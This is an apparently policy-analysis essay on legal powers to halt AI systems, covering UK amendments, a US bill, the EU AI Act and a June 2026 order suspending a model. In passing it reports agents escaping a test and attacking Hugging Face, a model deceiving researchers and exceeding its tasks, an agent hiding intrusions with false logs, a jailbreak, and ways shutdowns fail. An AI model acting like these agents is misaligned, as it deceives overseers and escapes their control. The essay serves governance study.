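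These patterns could easily be coincidences. Of six such powers, governments have used three in recent years (India's, the Emergencies Act and France's), and three have no known recent use (section 132, section 706 and, provisionally, Australia's). If three of the six share a feature unrelated to use, there is a one in ten chance that they are exactly the three used powers or exactly the three unused ones. Anyone who checks four such features has about a one in three chance of finding at least one perfect match.

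The selection of cases adds to this problem, because shutdowns make the news but an unused statute is noticed only if someone looks for it. Other democracies may have many loosely constrained powers that are easy to invoke but have never led to an order.

Comparing Indian states would be a better test than comparing countries, because the states share a constitution, a supreme court and a set of suspension rules, yet some shut down the internet repeatedly while others never do. A researcher who matched districts with similar unrest could check whether earlier shutdowns, the party in power or the police chief's preferences predicted the next shutdown order.

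## Proposed powers to halt AI systems

Neither section 132 nor section 706 clearly lets a government switch off an AI system, though a minister or president might be able to cut a data centre's connections. In 2026 members of the British Parliament and the US Congress proposed standing powers to halt AI systems directly. In August of that year the European Commission also became able to enforce its power to have AI models taken off the market.

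### New clause 12

The first British proposal was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules on protecting services such as energy, water and health care from cyber attacks. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it with help from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Eleven other MPs signed it, including two Conservatives.

The amendment, new clause 12, would have given ministers a power only through later regulations. Sobel (2026), in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, worded it so that regulations "may confer" on the secretary of state a power to direct the shutdown of data centres or AI systems. A government that disliked the idea could have chosen not to make the regulations.

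If ministers did write them, the trigger would have three parts. The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

1. something has compromised a computer system or network that an essential activity relies on;
2. an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" caused this or contributed to it;
3. the compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. This test is much stricter than the one in section 132.

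It is less strict than it looks in one respect, because the Bill's definition of a compromise includes anything that enables unauthorised access to a system (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, 2026). A minister could therefore act once an AI agent had created a way into the electricity network, before it had turned anything off.

The minister could direct data centre operators to shut down a whole data centre or a particular AI system. The clause set no time limit and required no vote, but unlike section 132, it required the minister to report the direction to Parliament within seven days, with reasons, and try to arrange a debate in each House.

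Under the clause, operators would also have to install any equipment they needed for a shutdown, keep a secure channel open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and fix its causes before restarting.

Neglecting these duties would have been an offence, but the clause did not expressly make it an offence to ignore a shutdown direction. Officials could have turned off systems themselves only if they reasonably believed that someone had neglected the duties or might be about to. An operator that had done all its exercises and then refused to switch off might therefore have committed no offence and given officials no grounds to act, though the regulations could presumably have dealt with this.

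The safeguards had a similar gap: the rights to written notice and to ask the High Court for relief, including compensation, expressly covered enforcement of the duties by officials but not the original direction. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that operators would get as much notice as possible of a planned shutdown, but the proposal's text provides for notice only of "action taken".

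ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the clause could be the first law anywhere to define superintelligence. That is a generous description, because the wording appears only in a duty to publish reports every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, and it mentions "superintelligent AI" as one example of a wider group of dangerous systems. The wording does not affect when a minister could order a shutdown.

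The House of Commons debated new clause 12 on 16 June 2026. The government had not endorsed the clause, and the Bill went to the House of Lords without it. On the day of the debate, the Commons rejected a separate clause on digital sovereignty by 255 votes to 77, according to Vaz (2026), in *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

### Lord Clement-Jones's clauses

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled a revised version in the Lords with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding of Winscombe. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) contains its text as of 26 August.

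The revised clause applies to AI providers as well as data centre operators. A provider is anyone who makes AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, so a foreign developer with British customers would qualify. Anyone who neglects the duties to prepare could go to prison for up to two years.

The revision also introduced a cross-referencing error. It added a subsection on penalties, which changed the numbering, but did not update the references to other subsections. As a result, the right to go to the High Court now depends on powers in a subsection that contains none. Parliament would have had to correct this before passing the clause.

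Clement-Jones also tabled a quite different clause on his own, which would give powers to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The Institute could set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect those systems, and require a company to suspend or restrict any that failed to meet the standards. It could do this even before anything had gone wrong, if a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the computer systems behind essential activities.

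This second clause is closer to ordinary product regulation than to an emergency power. Technical staff would decide by applying a published standard, and ministers would have to make rules on notice, representations and appeals. A company could anticipate an order and change its product to avoid it.

Kidron, supported by Clement-Jones and Harding, went further still with a clause on "red lines". A company would have to show that its AI product could not do certain things, such as evade shutdown or replicate itself, and the Institute would have to approve the product before anyone in Britain could use it. That would keep a dangerous system off the market, but proving that a general-purpose model cannot do something is very hard.

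### An attack from a rented rack

The wording of the two shutdown clauses matters a lot in practice. Suppose a criminal gang rents a few racks of computers in a data centre near London and runs its own copy of a freely downloadable AI model on them. The model breaks into a water company's control system and could poison the supply.

New clause 12 would probably not apply. It defines "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, and the gang has not shared its copy.

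This is awkward for the clause's supporters. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, said it would help if attackers were using British data centres maliciously or if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain, Computer Weekly reported. But a model still in development is usually not available to the public either, and it may not have compromised anything.

The Lords version fixes part of this. Its trigger covers any AI system "operating from data centres", so the gang's model would count. However, the minister may order the shutdown only of a data centre or an AI system deployed on a substantial scale. The gang's copy is neither, so to stop it the minister would have to shut down the whole data centre, including every other customer's computers.

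The operator would almost certainly unplug the gang's server racks as soon as someone called to explain. A request would work better than the formal power, as with the phone masts around Aldgate.

### The government's replies

Ministers did not rely on section 132 or the Civil Contingencies Act when they presented the Bill to the Lords that summer. The minister who opened the debate said the government had "no emergency power" within the existing cyber security regulations to respond to an incident that threatened national security, according to the transcript from Westminster Brief. Part 4 of the Bill would create one, and the minister called the directions issued under it "essential last-resort levers". The examples were a direction to a sector to follow new guidance and a direction requiring an organisation to remove an intruder from its network.

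The Earl of Effingham, for the Conservative opposition, complained that the Bill did not mention AI. It did not, but Part 4 applies whatever the cause of the threat. In the water company example, a minister could direct the company under Part 4 to disconnect the compromised controls. It is less certain that the minister could also direct the data centre to shut down the AI, because the direction has to concern a system that the data centre itself uses or relies on.

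Government amendments for the committee stage in September would widen Part 4 considerably. One would let ministers give "vendor-related directions", like those telecommunications companies received over Huawei. A minister who thought that goods or services from a supplier anywhere in the world posed a risk to national security could order an organisation to stop using them, or to remove, disable or modify equipment.

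An AI model that a hospital or power company uses over the internet would seem to count as a service. A minister could therefore use these directions to stop the country's essential services from using a particular model, while leaving it available to everyone else. This might remove much of the danger with a small fraction of the disruption that halting the AI system would cause.

The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the minister could, on national security grounds, forbid the recipient to reveal it. The government would still have to tell Parliament each year how many vendor-related directions it had given, and the amendment makes no exception for secret ones.

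In September the government refused to adopt a general shutdown power because, it said, the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". This is true of AI as a whole, because models run in many countries and people can download some of them. But both shutdown clauses concerned only a particular data centre or system in a particular emergency, and a minister can turn off a data centre in the UK.

By October the government's position had shifted somewhat. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, the minister for AI said Britain had to prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "act beyond their instructions" (Narayan, 2026). Officials were planning how to find out what had gone wrong, contain the risks and support the people affected. The minister also said the government was considering how the Bill could deal with loss of control over AI, for example by having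 companies report near misses. The statement did not mention a power to shut anything down.

The UK government tabled its own amendment on 19 October, with detailed regulations and a consultation with industry to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The clause that the House of Lords agreed on 26 October would let the authorities investigate AI agents that escape human oversight, but it would not give them a general power to shut down AI systems. The House of Commons must accept the Lords' changes before they can become law.

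### Arguments over a British power

Supporters appeal to sovereignty. Miotti said Britain is "not truly sovereign on AI" if it can't shut AI systems down when a threat arises on its own soil. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Sobel telling the Commons that the government can regulate data centres because they are in Britain. The argument is persuasive for data centres, since a government that can close an unsafe factory should be able to close an unsafe data centre.

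They also argue that companies should not be alone in being able to stop their own systems. Narayan concedes the general point, saying that Britain "cannot rely solely" on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. A company whose model is misbehaving has reasons to wait, because switching it off costs money and means admitting a fault. Clement-Jones called his proposal a "vital safety net" and, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, stressed that it would be a last resort and "democratically accountable". The duty to report to Parliament within seven days supports that description.

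Opponents reply that the power would miss most of the danger. Britain has no leading developer of general-purpose models, so the most capable systems that British people use come from abroad and often run there. A provider in California might obey a British direction by blocking British users, but the model would keep running and could still attack British networks. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports a related objection, that Britain also needs to reduce its reliance on foreign technology. That is a reason to do more, but it doesn't show that a shutdown power would be useless.

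A shutdown could also do serious harm. The minister who opened the Lords debate described data centres as holding everything from NHS patient records to financial systems. Closing one to stop an AI system might disrupt the services that the trigger is meant to protect, and the clauses do not expressly require a minister to consider this. The courts would probably require it anyway under the Human Rights Act.

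*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) criticises the government's October clause rather than the shutdown proposals, but some of the argument applies to both. Smith says that, after almost no debate, the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish them if they refuse. A developer could fall within the Bill merely because an energy company used its model.

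Smith's other worry is that companies would release new models later in Britain. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Delays can also weaken security, because defenders use the newest models to find flaws. Researchers had just used OpenAI's tools to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web.

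These figures are weak evidence about a halt power. Smith says the October clause would let the British state regulate AI for the first time, so the existing delays must have other causes, such as data protection law or commercial choices. A power that ministers could use only in a catastrophe would also give a company little reason to hold back a release, though regular inspections and compulsory tests might well give it one.

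### The United States

A bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI system, and would require developers to keep the ability to comply. It has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Unlike section 706, the bill would have a department give the order instead of the president, and the order would go to the developer instead of a communications company. That would avoid the dispute over whether section 706 covers computers. The same department fought for years to keep its criteria for shutting down mobile networks secret, so critics have some reason to want the criteria for an AI shutdown written into the statute.

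The duty to be able to comply has a precedent in California. In 2024 the state legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training the largest models. The shutdown would have covered the training itself and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and controlled. State officials could not have ordered a shutdown directly, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

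Supporters of such a duty point out that an order is useless if nobody has built the means to carry it out. Opponents of SB 1047 feared that it would discourage companies from publishing their models, despite the exception for copies outside the companies' control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

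The American government can evidently already restrict a model to some extent. In the Commons debate of June 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, warned about Britain's dependence on American technology and cited Washington's recent decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The decision limited who could use the model and did not shut it down, but it suggests that the American government is willing to intervene against a particular AI product.

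### The European Union

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026.

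The Commission may act "where necessary and appropriate", which is a loose test. Before asking a provider to reduce a systemic risk, it must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". The Act does not attach that condition to a withdrawal or recall, even though these are harsher measures. In practice, the EU courts would expect any measure to be proportionate, and the Commission would have trouble justifying a recall without an evaluation.

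The Act also encourages negotiation. Before it requests a measure, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. A provider facing a recall would have a strong reason to make such an offer.

Article 93 gives the Commission a power over products on sale in the EU. The Act does not apply to research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so the Commission could not use this power to stop a training run. It also could not stop people elsewhere from using a model it had forced off the European market. A recall would have little effect on a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

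No restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93 is publicly known. Very little can be inferred from this after four months, especially since models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

### How the powers compare

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Who must obey | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 132 | Threat to public safety, public health or national security | Secretary of state, through Ofcom | Communications providers | Suspension or restriction of a network or service |
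| Section 706, radio | Proclaimed war, threat of war or national emergency | President | Radio stations | Closure or government control |
| Section 706, wires | Proclaimed war or threat of war | President | Owners of wire facilities | Closure or government control |
| New clause 12 | AI-related compromise posing a catastrophic risk | Secretary of state | Data centre operators | Shutdown of a data centre or AI system |
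| Lords shutdown clause | Much the same, but covering more AI systems | Secretary of state | Data centre operators and AI providers | Shutdown of a data centre or widely deployed AI system |
| Lords clause on the AI Security Institute | Material risk to essential systems and failure to meet a standard | AI Security Institute | Providers and operators of frontier AI | Remedial action, including suspension or restriction |
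| Vendor-related directions | Risk to national security from a supplier | Secretary of state | Organisations that use the supplier | Ending use of a product, or disabling it |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |

The American House bill would create a shutdown power, like the first Lords clause, and would give the decision to use it to an official body with some technical staff, like the second.

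The two British shutdown clauses have the strictest trigger of any peacetime power in the table and give the minister the least choice. Section 132 allows partial restrictions, but under the shutdown clauses a minister could not direct a provider to disconnect its AI agents from the internet but keep its chatbot running, or to limit a model to customers whose identity the provider had checked. The minister would have to shut down the system or do nothing, unless the provider agreed to a milder measure.

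## Whether a standing AI halt power would go unused

The long disuse of sections 132 and 706 suggests a forecast for the proposed AI powers. As an argument from analogy, it runs:

1. Governments leave powers to suspend networks unused because an order brings political blame, people depend on the service, the evidence is uncertain when someone has to decide, and a request to the company usually achieves enough.
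2. A government with a power to halt AI systems would face the same barriers.
3. It would therefore leave that power unused too.

The first statement describes Britain and the United States fairly well, at least for large shutdowns, although Indian officials order shutdowns every year despite some of the same barriers. It is less clear that AI resembles the telephone network in these respects. The conclusion has also been tested directly once, when the American government took two AI models offline in June 2026.

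### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. A version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, went only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

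The order formally limited only who could use the two models. But Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationalities, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone, while its other models stayed available. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the practical effect "a global kill switch".

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the government most likely relied on export regulations. These let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. It is doubtful that the regulations cover foreigners who merely use a model over the internet. The House of Representatives had passed a bill that January to extend them to remote access.

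Access returned in stages. The last was Fable 5's worldwide return on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the technique that had worried the government. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law allocates the power to interrupt dangerous systems, points out that current AI laws almost entirely neglect reopening.

The episode refutes any general claim that democratic governments won't halt AI systems, but it does not show that they would use a standing power to do so. An official who can act by letter under export law has little reason to choose a statute with a strict trigger and a duty to report to Congress. An American halt power might therefore go unused while the government kept halting models by other means. This was also a single order from an administration already in a dispute with the company, so it is a poor basis for predicting how often other governments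 would act.

### Political blame and dependence

A minister who halted a popular AI system would cut off many voters. If 10 million Britons used the system every week, they would outnumber the customers of the hypothetical mobile operator in the earlier examples. Employers would notice too. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns of disruption to daily work around the world and advises organisations to plan for it.

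Customers usually depend less on one AI model than on a phone network, because many can switch to a rival model the same day. Reliance also takes time to develop. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the government acted, so few businesses could have relied on it yet. Its 19 days offline are therefore weak evidence that a government would halt a model that hospitals had used for a year.

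Blame also depends on where users live. Many of the people who lost Fable 5 were outside the United States and could not vote against anyone responsible. Foreign customers have noticed the risk of losing access. In a Proton survey reported by ITPro, 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services, amid concern in Britain and Europe about an American kill switch for cloud computing. Proton has an interest in that result because it sells alternatives to American online services.

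Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, doubts that anyone would use even a simple switch. He told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that the incentives are "just not aligned", because a shutdown harms competitiveness and disrupts operations. The company bears most of that harm, so his point is stronger for voluntary shutdowns than for government orders. But governments also care about their AI industries. Rozenshtein thought Washington wanted to settle the June dispute quickly because a long ban could weaken confidence in American AI.

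### Uncertain evidence

In June the government acted without waiting for agreement on how serious the danger was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that could turn Fable into a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

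A month later, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. Until then, a minister with a halt power would not have known which company to order to stop, whereas a minister who suspends a mobile network knows who runs it.

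Uncertainty is a serious barrier to using a halt power when nobody can identify the system responsible, but a weaker one when officials already suspect a particular model and do not insist on proof.

Most harmful AI systems seem to keep running. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis. Hardly any government had the power to halt AI, so this figure doesn't measure how often governments decline to use it. In some cases, such as a deepfake that had already spread, there may also have been little left to stop.

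His analysis of what was missing is more useful. People in a position to stop a system mostly lacked the legal authority when it caused fraud, deepfakes or biased decisions, and the technical means when the harm was physical or involved AI agents. A new legal power alone would therefore do least about agents, which most worried the sponsors of the American bill.

### Asking the company first

Companies sometimes hold back their own models without being ordered to. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relies on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. In June, Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 from the general public.

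Such decisions may make a government order less likely. But there is no sign that officials were about to block GPT-6.1 Astra, and limiting Mythos 5 did not exempt it from the June order. Both companies were also withholding something the public did not yet have, which is much easier than withdrawing a product that customers pay for and use every day.

A closer parallel to the police request at Aldgate came in June 2026, when OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model, under protest, at the government's request. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements with the AI companies. But the delay became public two weeks after the order to Anthropic, so OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. According to Sacks, officials had first asked Anthropic to fix Fable or withdraw it, and gave the order only when Anthropic declined.

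If an unused power works as a threat, one would expect to see a company refuse a request, the government order it to comply, and a second company then cooperate more readily. There is no public example of this sequence for section 132 or section 706. If companies continue to give way, a formal halt power could go unused because the threat of using it is enough.

### Where AI is easier or harder to halt

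Ordering an AI halt takes less organisation than shutting down a country's networks. Cutting off most of Britain would take about a dozen directions, but a model that runs only on its developer's servers can go offline after one letter. An AI order can also be much narrower. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from a Georgetown University research centre, describes measures that range from blocking a single internet address or disconnecting one chip to closing an entire data centre.

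The possible harm may also be greater, which should make officials more willing to act. But *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that governments may not be concerned enough to consider restrictions until there is an emergency. The June order is a counterexample, since Anthropic maintained that no harm had been shown.

Copies and servers abroad are a larger problem for halting AI than for suspending telephone service. A mobile operator needs masts near its customers, but a model can serve Britain from anywhere. This was the British government's main objection to an AI "kill switch" in September 2026. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the model stayed available elsewhere or if others developed it abroad, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which carries the BBC's report.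 Hale (2026) makes the same objection in the headline *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

The analogy with telecommunications powers works better for Britain than for the United States. A British minister would cut off British voters from a model that kept running overseas, and could probably get most of the benefit by calling the company. An American official can act against the developer directly, and many of the people affected live abroad.

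### An invented case

The break-even rule, *p* × *H* × *s* > *C*, shows how these differences could affect a decision. Suppose three million British workers use one company's AI agents, and each would lose $20 of output a day without them. A complete halt would then cost $60 million a day (*C*). Security officials think there is a 5% chance (*p*) that the agents are about to do $5 billion of damage (*H*) to hospital computer systems. A halt would prevent only 60% of that damage (*s*), because some copies run on other computers.

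The minister could instead have the company disconnect the agents from outside systems but leave its chatbot running. Suppose this costs $10 million a day and prevents 50% of the damage.

| | Complete halt | Agents disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving | $150m | $125m |
| Cost of one day | $60m | $10m |
| Net benefit after one day | $90m | $115m |
| Days until the cost equals the saving | 2.5 | 12.5 |

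Halting AI completely for a day and disconnecting only the agents for a day are both worthwhile, but disconnecting the agents is better and is the only one that might be politically feasible. If voters again give credit for only a tenth of the harm prevented, a measure's expected saving has to exceed ten times its cost. The complete halt has an expected saving of $150 million, short of the $600 million it would need, while disconnecting the agents has an expected saving of $125 million, just above the $100 million it would need.

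Duration matters as much as severity. If the complete halt lasted 19 days, as Fable's absence did, it would cost $1.14 billion, and the chance of an attack would have to be at least 38% to justify it. If four companies' agents were equally likely to be responsible, halting one company's agents would save only $37.5 million on average, less than the cost of a single day.

The rule becomes a poor guide when the possible harm is enormous. If the damage were a thousand times greater, a one-day halt would be justified at a probability of one in 50,000. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, so an official could use the rule to defend halting almost any capable model.

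### What happens if the company can't or won't act

The June order worked because Anthropic controlled the models and obeyed. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper published on 28 October, examines what American officials could do if such an order failed. It ranks the possible responses from the most precise to the most disruptive.

| Rung | Response | Who would carry it out | Why it might fail |
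|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily or cancel its passwords and keys | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has been compromised |
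| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges | Many companies must act, under laws that are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

As a last resort, officials might need to cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. The paper's main finding is that neither federal nor state authorities could currently do this quickly within the law. They might not know where the system was running. On-site backup power also kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The paper concludes that the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, and that the power grid is "at best a weak backstop".

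Colgan and colleagues imagine a case where this would matter. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it into an agent for cyber operations and runs it in rented data centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and gives the firm false logs to hide this. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

The paper's finding does not cover a civilisational emergency, in which officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. The paper also considers only American authority and does not assess controls on the model itself, the method used in the June halt. Its conclusion therefore applies to a moderately dangerous system that is not controlled by anyone willing to cooperate. For that situation, section 706 is a good example of an untested law on the fifth rung, because no court has decided how far it covers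 the internet.

Colgan and colleagues also argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. That criticism doesn't fit every proposal. The House bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and new clause 12 would have required British data centres to install equipment and hold exercises. But in Colgan and colleagues' example, the bill's duty would fall on a company that could not stop the agent. Perez found a similar gap in a survey of forty AI governance instruments. Only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could run again.

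An order that nobody can carry out is likely to stay unused, whatever ministers are willing to risk politically.

### Designs that might keep a power usable

Graduated orders have the best support from experience. The network and emergency orders that governments have given in India, France and Canada mostly affected a district, an app or particular people. According to CyberScoop, the House bill would require developers to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down a system, whereas the British clauses provide only for shutdown. Feldgoise and colleagues likewise tell officials to look for the least disruptive measure that would end the incident. But a mild order depends on the company's equipment. In June, a ban on foreign users became a ban on everyone because Anthropic couldn't distinguish foreign users from others. Mild orders are also easier to give for bad reasons.

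Drills would reveal that kind of problem in advance. They could also settle legal doubts like those the police had during the 2011 riots. A clearly marked switch is not enough. Perez describes an accident near Boston in February 2026 in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothes caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button beside them, and he later died. They faced no legal or political obstacle to pressing it. Perez also notes that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely needs them, so the drills would have to continue for years.

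The objection to drills is that they require working switches, which other people could misuse. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a built-in switch is itself a danger. One case that Perez cites gives this worry some support. An agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. This is a good reason to verify who is giving a stop command, and drills could test that verification too.

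Preset triggers would spare officials the decision. Refineries and chemical plants already have systems that shut down a process when conditions become hazardous. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants similar "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" for its own models. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data centre chips could stop unless they received a message from the authorities every minute. A system would then halt by default, and a minister would have to choose to keep it running.

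It is hard to decide what should trigger an automatic halt. A refinery's operators can measure pressure, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system has escaped control, and the system might falsify whatever its developer measures. In *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, Rosenfeld (2026) calls for mechanical breakers that would cut power to the internet in an emergency without waiting for government or industry. A false alarm could then cause a very expensive national shutdown, which no British or American official has ever been willing to order. Automatic halts make more sense for a single company's agents, where a false alarm might lose an afternoon's work.

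Automatic expiry limits the damage from a mistaken order, and in the invented case a complete halt stops being worthwhile after two and a half days. But time limits probably do not make officials more willing to act. Britain's emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and no government is known to have made any under the 2004 Act. India introduced a 15-day limit in 2020, and the number of shutdowns did not obviously change. Expiry can also let a dangerous system restart because officials missed a deadline, while determined officials can keep renewing an order. A better rule might let an order continue only if the government produced new evidence.

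Compensation could make companies less likely to resist. Britain's section 94 regime allowed grants to companies that lost money by complying, although no one has shown that this made them more cooperative. But compensation could mean taxpayers paying a company that had released something dangerous. Lawmakers could limit payment to halts that turned out to be unjustified, but officials would then have a financial reason never to admit a mistake. The cost might also deter them from ordering a halt at all, since a wrongful halt of 19 days would create a bill of more than $1 billion at the invented rate.

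Published reports would help Parliament or Congress find out whether a halt power worked, though they would not make an order easier to give. The FDA's reports on food recalls list formal letters as well as orders, so outsiders can see what happened when companies refused. A report on a halt power could count requests, refusals, drills, and orders that officials considered but rejected. Some American proposals include prompt notice to lawmakers. According to an article published by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the House bill, a department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents.

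Reporting duties are easy to neglect. British ministers, for example, produced no report under the Communications Act for seven years. Attackers might also learn from detailed reports which measures work, and an official who has to report "no orders" every year might feel pressure to find a use for the power.

### Abuse, and disuse as restraint

The June order is a strong reason to doubt the assumption behind all these designs, that a halt power should be easier to use. The government used a law that Congress had not written for the purpose, gave no detailed reasons and published no standard that a model had to meet. It was also already in a dispute with the company. Earlier in 2026 it had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a step that Rozenshtein considers legally dubious, and Anthropic was still in court fighting its exclusion by the Pentagon.

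The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. This does not prove that the order was a punishment. Sacks called it a reluctant last resort after the company had, in his account, put its product ahead of safety, and Anthropic later built a filter against the jailbreak. But an outsider cannot tell a security measure from retaliation when the evidence is secret and the government applies the measure to only one company.

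Abuse of a halt power could do harm well beyond lost output, because a president who can take a company's best product offline in one evening has leverage over everything else the company does, including how its models answer questions about an election. The company might change its behaviour without receiving an order. Successful threats would then be the most harmful form of the power, because a court would have no order to review, even though such threats look like an efficient way to prevent dangerous releases.

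On this view, the disuse of sections 132 and 706 is an achievement. A power with no recorded uses has at least done little direct damage. Goitein credits earlier presidents with restraint, and some of the known decisions support this. The senior commanders who refused to close the network around Aldgate in 2005 had good reasons, as did the police who decided against a shutdown in 2011. In India, by contrast, the power to suspend telecommunications is so easy to use that officials in some states turn to it routinely.

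The argument is weaker as a reason to have no AI statute at all. The American government had no dedicated halt power in June, but it issued its order anyway. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must provide standards and a process. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for something similar days before the order. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

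Such a law would restrain officials only if they could not halt a model by other means. Congress would have to bar them from using export letters or informal demands to do so, much as California's law on mobile shutdowns applies however officials cause the interruption. Congress could also require the government to explain why it treats one model differently from others with the same abilities, as British judges required of the Treasury in the Bank Mellat case.

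These safeguards would take time that an emergency might not allow. One contributor to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* warns that authority can be so concentrated that it invites abuse or too diffuse to be useful when it matters. A possible compromise would let one official halt a model for two or three days and require independent assessors and a judge to approve anything longer. A malicious official could still do harm in that time, particularly in the last days of an election campaign. But under this rule, the government would have had to justify the June order to the assessors and a judge by the following Monday.
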